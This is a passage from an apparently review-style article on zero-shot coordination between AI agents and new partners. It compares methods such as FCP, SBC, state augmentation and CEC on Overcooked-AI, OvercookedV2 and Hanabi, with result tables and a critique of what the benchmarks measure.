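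For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with partners from every training method. Because everyone played with every kind of agent, differences in skill between participants mattered less than in Carroll and colleagues' study. Participants earned 10 cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents. Teams with the FCP agent served significantly more soups than teams with the self-play, population or human-model agent (p < 0.001 in each case), and FCP did not do clearly worse than a rival in any kitchen. Participants also preferred it overall, though only narrowly over the human-model agent (p = 0.047).

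The participants' games may partly explain why. In kitchens with two pots, people and the FCP agent each used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one. Carroll and colleagues had seen the same problem in Asymmetric Advantages, where a self-play agent waited at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one.

This study also retested the 2019 result. The human-model agent again beat the self-play agent when paired with real people, so that gain held up in a second laboratory. But it no longer served significantly more soups than the population agent. The population now had 32 members instead of three, and Strouse and colleagues suggest that three had been too few to keep any variety. Part of the 2019 gain was therefore probably due to a weak baseline. However, their human model learned from less data, 12,000 time steps per kitchen instead of 18,000, although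 they noticed no loss in its performance.

FCP can't prepare an agent for partners whose goals differ from those of its training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that offers onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every self-play partner learns to make onion soup regardless of its seed, and its earlier checkpoints are worse at making the same soup. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably make tomato soup anyway, and the FCP agent then spoils it.

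### What the average reward missed

An agent can score well on average across partners and still fail badly in rare situations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures with hand-written tests, much as programmers test software. Each test puts the agent in an unusual situation where the right action is obvious. For example, if the partner is blocking the onion dispenser but there is an onion on the counter, the agent should take that onion. In another test, the partner stops moving, as if the person had left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

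Knott and colleagues developed the tests in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, then designed four new kitchens for the experiment in case they had fitted their approach to the old ones. They ran each test 50 times and also measured the average reward with 20 simulated partners: ten imitations of people and ten planning programs with human-like flaws built in.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65 percent of the tests. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed planner scored 86 percent on unusual situations and 95 percent on unusual partners. It also scored 75 percent on tests that require remembering what the partner has done, although it had almost no memory.

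The average reward had mostly not revealed these weaknesses, and sometimes it was misleading. Starting practice games from situations that had come up between human players clearly raised the test scores. But the average reward stayed level for agents that trained with imitations of people and fell for those that trained with planners, so a researcher who chose methods by average reward would have dropped this technique.

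Knott and colleagues also compared an agent trained with 20 imitations of people to one trained with ten imitations and ten planners. The second agent earned a much higher average reward but did no better on the tests. They say the most likely reason is that the 20 partners used to measure the reward were also a mixture of imitations and planners. These partners were all new to the agent, but the measured gain probably depended on their resemblance to its training partners.

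The two measures did sometimes agree. Training with several imitations of people instead of one improved both.

One weakness of the tests is that they cover only what their designers thought of and ignore how often each situation comes up. An agent that fails in a one-in-a-million situation may still be the better partner. Knott and colleagues reply that a system with enough users will eventually meet its rare situations, which a human study of any reasonable size will probably miss. In their early trials with people, behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything. Another weakness is that many of the tests have the same right answer whoever the partner is, so failing one doesn't necessarily show a failure to coordinate.

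### Partners trained by a different method

Standard cross-play uses partners from other runs of the same algorithm. In their 2022 paper on a method called Any-Play, Lucas and Allen proposed a harder version, inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partner comes from a different algorithm. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reproduces their definition. In the notation used earlier, for an algorithm α from a set of algorithms, it is:

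Inter-algorithm cross-play = E[S(A, B, M)], where A comes from α and B from any other algorithm in the set

This test can expose a method whose runs all learn the same habit, a problem that standard cross-play can miss, as Jha and colleagues pointed out.

A new partner may also come from someone else's implementation of the same algorithm, which is a bigger change than a new seed but a smaller one than a new algorithm. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this case for Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method for zero-shot coordination. In Other-Play, the agent trains with copies of itself while the training procedure shuffles interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, so an arbitrary preference for one of them earns nothing. Wolski and colleagues produced 22 versions by varying details such as the network type and learning rate schedule.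 They discarded 11 that performed poorly even in self-play and trained each version from eight seeds.

Agents averaged 4.89 points when paired with agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from different versions. This supports the usual practice of testing only with new seeds, provided everyone uses the same algorithm. The result comes from one algorithm in one game, Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi.

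A different kind of partner makes a much larger difference. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a method that discourages private codes by training agents to interpret a partner's moves without assuming any agreed meaning. It compares the method with Other-Play in three-player Hanabi. One set of test partners is Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players:

| Method | Copies of itself | Other runs of the same method | Clone Bot |
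|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Lead of Off-Belief Learning | −3.46 | +3.05 | +0.92 |

Off-Belief Learning scores lower than Other-Play in self-play but higher in standard cross-play. It also scores higher with Clone Bot, but its lead is 70 percent smaller than in cross-play, and the reported uncertainties are large enough to leave some doubt about the remaining lead. Off-Belief Learning agents score only 0.11 points lower in cross-play than in self-play, but about 7 points lower with Clone Bot, so a small gap between self-play and cross-play doesn't show that agents can play well with any partner.

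Language models may behave differently, because they usually don't learn a game by playing it with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) paired two models from 2025 in Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, with no sign of the collapse that occurs when self-play agents play with unfamiliar partners. The paper calls this preliminary evidence, and it comes from a single pair of models.

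### Rankings and gains in 2026

In its developers' own tests, FCP outperformed self-play with both simulated partners and people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since compared it with newer methods, including their own State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. SBC produces varied partners by deducting points when they approach certain game situations. A partner that loses points for using one corridor, for example, learns to make soup by another route. The main agent then trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

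These are the average cross-play scores, with ten seeds per method. E3T trains with partners that act partly at random, and CEC, Jha and colleagues' method, trains across many kitchens.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
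| SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

FCP still outscores self-play in this comparison, by 40 to 130 points depending on the kitchen. When each agent is paired with a copy of itself, self-play instead beats FCP in all four kitchens, by 29 to 128 points. E3T's gain over self-play is less consistent, since it is close to zero in Counter Circuit and E3T scores lower than self-play in Cramped Room.

However, each method in this table has its own test partners. FCP agents play with other FCP agents, and SBC agents play with other SBC agents. SBC's lead over FCP is therefore S(A, A′, M) − S(B, B′, M), and some of it may come from having a better partner. To measure one agent's gain over another, researchers need to test both with the same partners.

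Kang and colleagues also ran tests that come closer to this. They paired the agents with partners from other methods and report that SBC again did best. Then 40 people played with the agents without knowing which method was which. SBC scored highest in all five kitchens and collided with people least often per soup, while the older methods did well only in some kitchens. SBC has therefore ranked first through three changes of partner, although so far only in tests by its own developers.

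The size of SBC's gain is less certain because the baseline differs between studies. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents score 200 with themselves and 10 with partners they were not trained with. Gessler and colleagues trained self-play agents with essentially the same algorithm, and theirs scored 199 with themselves and 138 with new partners. SBC's gain in this kitchen is therefore 150 points over Kang and colleagues' baseline but only 22 over Gessler and colleagues'.

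Neither paper explains the difference. Wolski and colleagues cite a 2025 finding, which may be relevant, that two technical settings of this algorithm can noticeably change how well its agents play with unfamiliar partners. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but used the published code for the older methods, which might have done better with the same amount of tuning.

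Comparing SBC with and without its penalized partners avoids most of these problems, because only the training partners change. Without them, SBC's cross-play score in Counter Circuit drops from 168 to 38. E3T, which supplies two of SBC's other components, also scores 38 there. The penalized partners therefore seem to account for nearly all of SBC's gain over E3T in this kitchen.

Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained with many different partners often learns behaviour that is tolerable with all of them but doesn't really adapt to any. Their method sorts the training partners into groups and trains a specialist for each group. To measure how similar two pairs of partners are, they swap members between the pairs and divide the swapped pairs' total score (cross-play) by the original pairs' total score (self-play). The ratio is 1 if the swapped pairs do as well as the original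 ones and 0 if they earn nothing. During a game, a separate network predicts what the new partner intends to do, such as fetching an onion, and the program uses the specialist for the group that fits best.

In the signalling game with Alice and Bob, this method did about as well as a single agent when the training pool was small, and better when it was large. In Overcooked, too, its lead over a single agent grew with the size of the pool. FCP's scores may therefore have levelled off at 32 seeds because one agent could not make use of more variety, and not because there was nothing more to learn from further partners. However, the unfamiliar Alices in the signalling game came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, so that result does not cover partners trained in other ways.

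## Is failure with a new partner a failure to coordinate?

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues earned less than half as many points with strangers as with their training partners. The strangers may have learned incompatible conventions, such as walking in opposite directions. Poor state coverage could also be a cause, meaning that the agents had met too few of the possible game situations in training. Even a stranger with compatible conventions might leave a dish on a counter that the agent's training partner never used, and the agent may not know what to do with a dish there.

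The cause of the failure affects which gains we should expect to transfer. A method that raises cross-play scores by showing agents more situations should also help in other tasks where the only difficulty with new partners is that they are unfamiliar, but it may not help in tasks where partners have to agree on what a signal means.

### Two guessing games

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to look like a coordination problem without being one. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two light bulbs. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so button 3 lights either bulb 6 or bulb 7. Bob sees which bulb is lit before he guesses. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

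Even-numbered bulbs always mean "cat" and odd-numbered bulbs always mean "dog", whichever button Alice presses, so the two players have nothing to agree on. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents succeeded with their training partners and failed with new ones. Each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. Suppose there are ten buttons and each Alice sticks to one. Her Bob then sees only two of the 20 bulbs in training. A new Alice has a one in ten chance of using the button he trained with. Otherwise he sees an unfamiliar bulb and guesses right about half the time, so the pair averages 1 point instead of 10.

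More varied experience solves this problem. When Gessler and colleagues trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he got a perfect score with every Alice.

The Button Game is adapted from the Cat-Dog game in *Off-Belief Learning*, where the players do have to agree on a signal. Alice again sees the pet and Bob doesn't. She can turn on a light for free, but it has no fixed meaning. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game and gains 0.5.

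A pair that trains together can use the light to mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns 10 points. When *Off-Belief Learning* paired ten self-play agents with one another, the agents earned 10 points in about half the pairings and lost 10 in the rest, so the average was close to zero. The SP-XP gap is therefore about 10 points, close to the 9 in the Button Game example, so its size doesn't show that the two games pose different problems.

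The remedy that solves the Button Game doesn't work in the Cat-Dog game. Bob has already seen the light on and off many times, but he doesn't know what a new Alice means by it. Agents that train with a random partner learn to end the game for 1 point. The best plan with a stranger is to give up points to remove the barrier, which leaves 5 points after a correct guess. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning find this plan and score 5 with both training partners and strangers. If Bob reads the light the way Alice intends with probability q, signalling earns 20q − 10 points on average, so it beats removing the barrier only when q is above 75 percent.

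Many language models overestimate that probability. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of the game and told them to aim for a high score in cross-play. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean "cat", although it wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either meaning. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention in its reasoning.

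Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did find the safe plan. Results for newer and larger models vary. Hayler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often when they reason for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. When the models shared a short written statement of general coordination principles, they consistently took the 5 points. The models were given the rules of a tiny game, so unfamiliar situations are unlikely to explain their failures. The mixed teams of language models in Hanabi, which didn't collapse in this way, may have had an easier task because a Hanabi hint is true whatever convention the partner follows.

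### Showing agents more of the kitchen

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked-AI is more like the Button Game than the Cat-Dog game. They had played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online, and even in Cramped Room the agents got stuck if the person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they could do every remaining step.

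To test this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and another ten with what they call state augmentation. Before each of ten rounds of training, they had every pairing of agents in the second group play some games and saved every tenth game state in a shared pool. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, starting its games from states drawn at random from the pool. Both groups trained for the same number of time steps. The agents in the second group therefore practised playing from situations that different agents had reached together, even though they only trained with copies of themselves.

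In this table, the first number is for ordinary self-play and the second for state augmentation:

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 → 259 | 257 → 255 | 2 → 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 → 277 | 278 → 276 | 0 → 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 → 269 | 96 → 198 | 118 → 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 → 200 | 138 → 193 | 61 → 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 → 184 | 59 → 140 | 104 → 44 |

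Cross-play scores rose sharply in all three kitchens that had a substantial gap. The worst failures also disappeared. In Forced Coordination, for example, some pairs of ordinary agents averaged less than one soup per game, but every pair of augmented agents did well. Gessler and colleagues concluded that poor state coverage causes most of the gap and that Overcooked-AI is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

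### How well does the conclusion hold up?

State augmentation removed 87 percent of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58 percent in Counter Circuit and 40 percent in Coordination Ring, or 57 percent across the three kitchens together. This supports the claim that it removed most of the gap overall, but Gessler and colleagues also say that they nearly closed the gap in all layouts, which is too strong for Coordination Ring.

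Coordination Ring is also the kitchen where we would most expect a real conflict, because neither walking direction is better than the other. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of agents that train as a team, describes it as a simple task that every tested method solved adequately. So the kitchen is easy for agents that train together but hard for new partners, as we would expect if the difficulty lies in agreeing on a direction.

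But the remaining gap of 71 points probably overstates the conflict, because it grew partly through some agents scoring higher with their own copies. About half of the augmented agents scored much as before with their own copies, while others found faster routines worth around 300 points. Suppose that half score 220, half score 318, and a mixed pair works at the slower agent's pace. Cross-play would then average 242 points even if no two agents got in each other's way, and the gap would be 27 points. That leaves about 44 points for real conflicts or situations that the agents still hadn't practised. In Counter Circuit, which is larger and has more possible situations, insufficient practice could easily account for much of the remaining gap.

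A more serious concern is that the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later played each other in the test, so each agent had practised in situations created by its test partners. This makes the 8-point gap in Forced Coordination a less reliable guide to how these agents would do with partners from elsewhere. State augmentation also doesn't solve zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, since designers working independently can't collect states from one another's agents. Gessler and colleagues use it to diagnose the cause of the gap, which requires giving agents the missing situations. If agents still failed after practising in the exact situations where they had failed before, poor coverage could not have been the cause.

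The diagnosis depends on the agents not having developed a shared convention. Gessler and colleagues argue that the agents couldn't have done so because they never trained together. However, all ten drew their starting states from the same pool. If six of the ten walk clockwise at first, most of the saved states from Coordination Ring may show chefs already moving clockwise, and every agent then gets more practice at continuing that way. Over ten rounds, the majority's direction could spread to the whole group. The gap would then shrink because of a shared convention rather than better coverage.

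Researchers could check this by training two groups of ten with separate pools and pairing agents from one group with agents from the other. The augmented agents should still do well if coverage is the main cause, but many of these pairings would fail if each group had settled on its own convention. Gessler and colleagues tested pairings only within each group, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

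The distinction is also less sharp in a kitchen than in the two guessing games. Both chefs see everything, so when they meet head-on, either can turn round. An agent that has practised from such positions can give way to both kinds of partner without agreeing on a direction beforehand. In the Cat-Dog game, by contrast, Bob gets only one guess and learns what Alice meant only after making it.

### The same kitchens with other training settings

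The gap also varies between studies. Kang and colleagues' much larger gap in Forced Coordination was not an exception. Their self-play agents also had gaps of 246 points in Coordination Ring, 126 in Counter Circuit and 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found almost none. Cramped Room has few good strategies, so the gap there looks more like the result of fragile agents than of incompatible conventions. This fits the coverage explanation, but it also means that the size of a gap doesn't depend only on the kitchen.

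The entropy coefficient, a setting that controls how strongly training rewards an agent for varying its actions, may be partly responsible. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that this coefficient greatly affects cross-play in Overcooked, Hanabi and Yokai. It also proves that, under idealized conditions, a high enough value leads every training run to the same policy, so agents from different runs do as well together as training partners. Rewarding varied actions takes agents into more situations and also discourages arbitrary choices, so this result is compatible with both explanations of the gap.

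Agents with a small gap can still score lower with strangers than agents with a large one. In Counter Circuit, the FCP agents that Kang and colleagues trained scored 103 with copies of themselves and 107 with strangers, a gap of only 4 points. The researchers' own SBC agents scored 246 with copies and 168 with strangers, a gap of 78. Someone who has to work with an unfamiliar agent is therefore better off with an SBC agent, despite the larger gap.

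Even if state coverage explained every failure with a new partner, Overcooked-AI would still test something useful. A household robot that freezes when someone puts a plate in the wrong place has failed its owner, whether or not researchers call this a coordination failure. Gessler and colleagues say that the original game has been a challenging test for ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ much more in skill and strategy. They object to what researchers infer from the score. A method can do well with strangers in Overcooked-AI just by preparing agents for more situations, so its success is weak evidence that the agents can reach an agreement.

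### The StarCraft precedent

Researchers who study teams that train together had already found that SMAC, a popular StarCraft benchmark, didn't require the ability they were using it to measure. Each agent in SMAC controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield, so a high win rate seemed to show that the agents could respond to one another with limited information.

*SMACv2* (2022) tested this by training agents whose only inputs were which unit they controlled and how many time steps had passed. On the easy maps, these agents won as often as agents that received the usual observations. They did much worse over the full set of maps, but still won a good share of battles on some of the hard ones, including one where 27 units face 30.

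The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, makes it much harder to win with memorized moves. It picks each team's units and starting positions at random in every battle and varies attack range by unit type (*AIR*, 2024).

But randomness did not guarantee that the hidden information would matter. In *AgentMixer* (2024), agents with the usual partial view in SMACv2 performed about as well as agents that could see the full state. This is a single comparison, and the agents with the full view may have failed to use it. Still, it suggests that researchers need to check a replacement benchmark in the same way as the original.

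### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make hidden information matter. In their experiments, each chef sees only two cells in every direction and starts at a random position. The kitchen has several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random at the start and after each delivery. A block in the kitchen displays the current recipe, but only a chef who is close enough can see it. The right dish earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Without that penalty, a chef could ignore its partner and alternate between the two possible dishes.

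Restricting the view was not enough by itself. In versions of the original five kitchens with limited vision, self-play teams scored about as well as earlier agents that could see everything, and Gessler and colleagues don't consider these versions truly challenging. They therefore designed three new types of layout in which one chef knows the recipe and the other has to find it out, each in a simple and a larger version:

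- Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the Cat-Dog game. The informed chef can invent a signal, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, or pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but both chefs find out whether a delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code while they play.
- Demo Cook has neither a button nor feedback. The uninformed chef has to watch which ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

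With their training partners, self-play agents averaged between 145 and 194 points in these layouts. The cross-play scores, with ten seeds per method, were far lower:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
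| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Most of these agents scored zero or less in the first four layouts, no better than a pair that stands still. Self-play agents relied on private signals, such as an ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

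The results for state augmentation are a direct test of whether a gain from the old kitchens carries over. State augmentation raised the cross-play score by an average of 79 points in the three original kitchens with a large gap, and by 29 in the new layouts. The largest gain there, 76 points, was in the simple Demo Cook layout. In the four layouts that require an agreed signal, state augmentation never brought the score above zero. This is strong evidence that OvercookedV2 poses a problem that practice in more situations doesn't solve.

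FCP's gain over self-play also depends on the layout. Its cross-play scores are 18 to 101 points higher than self-play's in the first four layouts, but 35 and 27 points lower in the two Demo Cook layouts. However, FCP agents scored only 22 points with their own copies in the simple Demo Cook layout, compared with 172 for self-play, so they may never have learned the task properly. Gessler and colleagues used only eight self-play agents to build FCP's training pool and say that a larger pool might help. They also note that an FCP agent's own copy is an unfamiliar partner. If the agents can barely cook, a score of 1 with new partners is little evidence of whether they can coordinate.

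Other-Play lost fewer points than self-play in the first four layouts but solved none of them. It requires the designer to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. Gessler and colleagues shuffled only the two recipe ingredients, so agents could still invent signals based on anything else, such as a position in the room. They expected agents trained with Off-Belief Learning to press the button in Grounded Coordination and to struggle to form a protocol, but did not test this.

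Scores for the simple Demo Cook layout have since risen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents that averaged 117 points there in cross-play, compared with 47 in the original study. They attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on itself. Gessler and colleagues had placed the view within a fixed map of the kitchen, and with that map, agents tended to form extra conventions tied to particular positions. Ordinary self-play also rose from 36 to 104 points in the new setup, but the network differs too, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

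Benintendi and colleagues also introduced MATE, a method in which each agent can see where its partner is directing its attention. MATE averaged 132 points, only 15 more than Other-Play with the same view of the kitchen. The change of view was therefore associated with a much larger gain than MATE was.

This suggests that the simple Demo Cook layout resembles the Button Game more than its designers intended. An ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe whatever conventions the partner follows, so an agent with enough experience or a better view can work it out. The simple Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol layouts are more likely to pose a real coordination problem, since self-play and state augmentation both scored below zero there. Benintendi and colleagues tested only the simple Demo Cook layout, so their results don't show whether a different view would help in the others.

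## Do gains on one layout carry over to other layouts?

FCP outperformed self-play in all four kitchen layouts where Kang and colleagues trained agents from scratch with both methods. But retraining can take billions of time steps per layout, so most research on new layouts tests agents that have already been trained.

### Agents trained in a single kitchen

Jha and colleagues tested agents trained in a single kitchen on 100 new layouts. The E3T and FCP agents both scored zero.

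An FCP agent learns to work with many partners, but only in one kitchen, with the pots and onions always in the same places. Jha and colleagues think such agents learn to walk to a particular cell and interact there, rather than the more general task of cooking onions and delivering soup. When they mapped where self-play agents went in Counter Circuit, they found that the agents kept to a fixed route and seemed to use at most one pot.

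Three other methods that train with varied partners in one kitchen (MEP, CoMeDi and PACE) also failed when Zhang and colleagues tested them in 100 generated kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) introduced *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (OGC), a benchmark for cooperation with new partners in new layouts. As a preliminary check, they trained an agent in one standard kitchen and tested it in all five, and its score dropped steeply. The same type of network averaged 217 points when it trained in all five, so it was capable of learning them all.

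In an earlier study, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied both the levels that agents trained on and the population they trained with. According to Jha and colleagues, McKee's team found that more varied levels helped agents collaborate on new ones, but didn't test the agents with people or compare the benefit of varied levels with that of varied partners. They measured variety in levels by counting unique levels, so a thousand kitchens that differ only in the position of one pot would count as a thousand levels. They suggested that future work look for a more sophisticated measure.

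### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent in self-play across a huge number of generated kitchens. In the notation used earlier, the training objectives are:

FCP: the average of S(A, P, M) over a pool of partners P, in one kitchen M

CEC: the average of S(A, A, M) over many kitchens M

A CEC agent trains only with a copy of itself, and other self-play agents do badly with new partners. Jha and colleagues thought a CEC agent would do better because constantly changing the kitchen would teach it how the task works.

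The first test used a small custom game, Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid without walls, with two goal squares at equal distances from both. The players lose 1 point at every time step and gain 3 points for each step in which they occupy different goals. Self-play agents learn with their own copy who goes up and who goes down, then fail with an unfamiliar partner that learned the reverse. FCP agents did better with unfamiliar partners but failed when the goals moved.

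CEC agents trained with random starting and goal positions, but never in the arrangement that the other agents had trained on. Jha and colleagues calculate that a perfect partner would score 0.955 out of 1 in that arrangement, because the players need three steps to reach the goals. CEC agents from different seeds scored 0.931 there and 0.966 across 100 new arrangements.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that produces a new kitchen as follows:

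- It picks one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything except the walls and floor.
- It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that the players can reach, then adds another of each on any free wall.
- It places the two players at random, one on each side if the kitchen is divided.
- It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and pads them with extra walls to a 9 × 9 grid.
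- It discards the kitchen if the objects are in the same positions as in one of the test kitchens.

This can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The CEC agents trained across them for 3 billion time steps. The comparison agents trained for the same number of steps in a single kitchen, so CEC had no advantage in training time.

CEC agents averaged 131 points in cross-play in the five standard kitchens, more than the self-play, FCP and E3T agents that had trained there. They also far outscored those agents in the 100 new kitchens. With partners from other methods, they did about as well as population-trained agents, which makes it less likely that all CEC agents happened to learn the same habit. With people, CEC agents outscored FCP agents but not E3T agents in two of the standard kitchens.

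CEC's lead over FCP in the standard kitchens is less certain. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, FCP averaged 160 points over four of those kitchens, while CEC averaged 132, close to Jha and colleagues' figure for CEC over all five. The game settings may differ between the two studies, so the similar CEC scores could be a coincidence. Still, FCP seems to have been a weaker baseline in Jha and colleagues' study than in Kang and colleagues'. Even if CEC scores lower than FCP, its result is impressive because its agents had never seen the exact kitchens in which the FCP agents trained.

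Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of a CEC agent, each in one standard kitchen, for 100 million steps, about 3 percent of the original training. The copies improved with new partners in the kitchens they were fine-tuned in, but they averaged 42 points in the 100 generated kitchens, less than the original CEC agents.

The same happened when Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random. These agents averaged 28 points in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for plain CEC. But in the generated kitchens they averaged 58, 16 more than the fine-tuned agents. They reached only about half of CEC's reward in training, so they may have needed a larger network or more time. Plain CEC had not finished learning after 3 billion steps either, so its results could improve with more training.

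### Who designs the training kitchens?

CEC's generator follows rules that guarantee a usable kitchen. Ruhdorfer and colleagues took on a harder problem by training agents in kitchens whose walls are not copied from the standard kitchens, and they compared four ways to produce them.

The simplest method is domain randomisation, which places up to 15 walls and one or two of each object at random. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) also starts with random kitchens but returns to those where the agent seems to have the most to learn. ACCEL does the same but also edits the kitchens, for example by moving a pot or turning a wall into floor.

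The fourth method, PAIRED, uses a reinforcement learning agent to design the kitchen by placing one object at a time. Two other agents then train in the kitchen, and the designer's reward is based on the gap between their scores. This gap estimates regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score the agent gets. The designer gets no reward for an impossible kitchen, where both agents score zero, or for one that both find equally easy. In principle, this pushes the designer towards kitchens that are difficult but possible.

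Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents with each method for about 400 million time steps. They tested the agents in self-play in the five standard kitchens and in 32 layouts made mostly by rotating, mirroring and squeezing a simple square kitchen. They also tried several networks, including a mixture of experts, which sends different parts of the input through different small networks.

| Source of training kitchens | Standard kitchens, simpler network | Standard kitchens, mixture of experts | Transformed kitchens, mixture of experts |
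|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 0.5 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The standard kitchens themselves | 204 | 217 | not reported |

PAIRED with the mixture of experts was the best method, but it scored only 13 points in the standard kitchens, which is less than one soup per game. Agents trained in those kitchens served almost eleven soups per game. PAIRED averaged 33 points in Asymmetric Advantages, where one player can do the whole job, but only about 3 in Forced Coordination and 1 in Counter Circuit.

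PAIRED's lead over random kitchens also depends on the network, since PAIRED scored lower than the random generator when both used the simpler network. Among the transformed kitchens, it did better in medium and small rooms but worse in large and squeezed ones. Scores varied a lot within each group, even though the best strategy in a mirrored or rotated kitchen is just the original best strategy, mirrored or rotated.

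These failures are partly due to the training kitchens. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and many others required long detours. None of the methods checked for this, and even PAIRED's designer produced some impossible kitchens late in training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that the designers tended to settle on simple, open kitchens, which don't prepare agents for narrow corridors. The PAIRED agent did well in its training kitchens by the end, so more of the same training might not have helped much.

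They also paired the agents with partners that had trained in the standard kitchens. With an FCP population, the PAIRED agent averaged 31 points, more than twice its self-play score. Much of that score came from the partners, which could make soup on their own in some kitchens. A program that acted at random averaged 21 points with them, so the PAIRED agent added about 10. Even the agent that had trained in all five kitchens averaged only 70 with these partners, compared with 217 with a copy of itself. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the population included partners of low and medium skill, but it also suggests that knowing a kitchen is not enough to work well with unfamiliar partners.

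### Choosing harder kitchens

Automatic curriculum design methods choose what an agent practises next. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) argue that regret is the wrong basis for that choice in a cooperative game. They use the score instead, favouring combinations of kitchen and partner in which the agent has scored lowest.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent earns 40 points with its partner in a kitchen where 60 is possible, and 200 in another where 240 is possible. Regret is 20 in the first kitchen and 40 in the second, so a regret-based method picks the second, where the agent already does well, while the score-based method picks the first.

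You et al. began with 6,000 random kitchens on a 7 × 5 grid, using a path-finding program to check that players could reach the objects in each one. The agent trained with earlier versions of itself that no longer learned. Each of these partners had a store of up to 1,000 kitchens in which it and the agent had scored badly. The training program picked the partner whose store contained the lowest score, then either replayed one of that partner's stored kitchens or tried a new one. Over time, the stores filled with harder kitchens.

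When paired with a human proxy in five kitchens it had not trained in, the agent scored higher in all five than agents trained on random kitchens, with PLR, or with MAESTRO, a regret-based method from competitive games that also varies both kitchens and partners. These results come from only three training seeds. With 20 human participants, the agent ranked first in four of the five kitchens, but not in the hardest.

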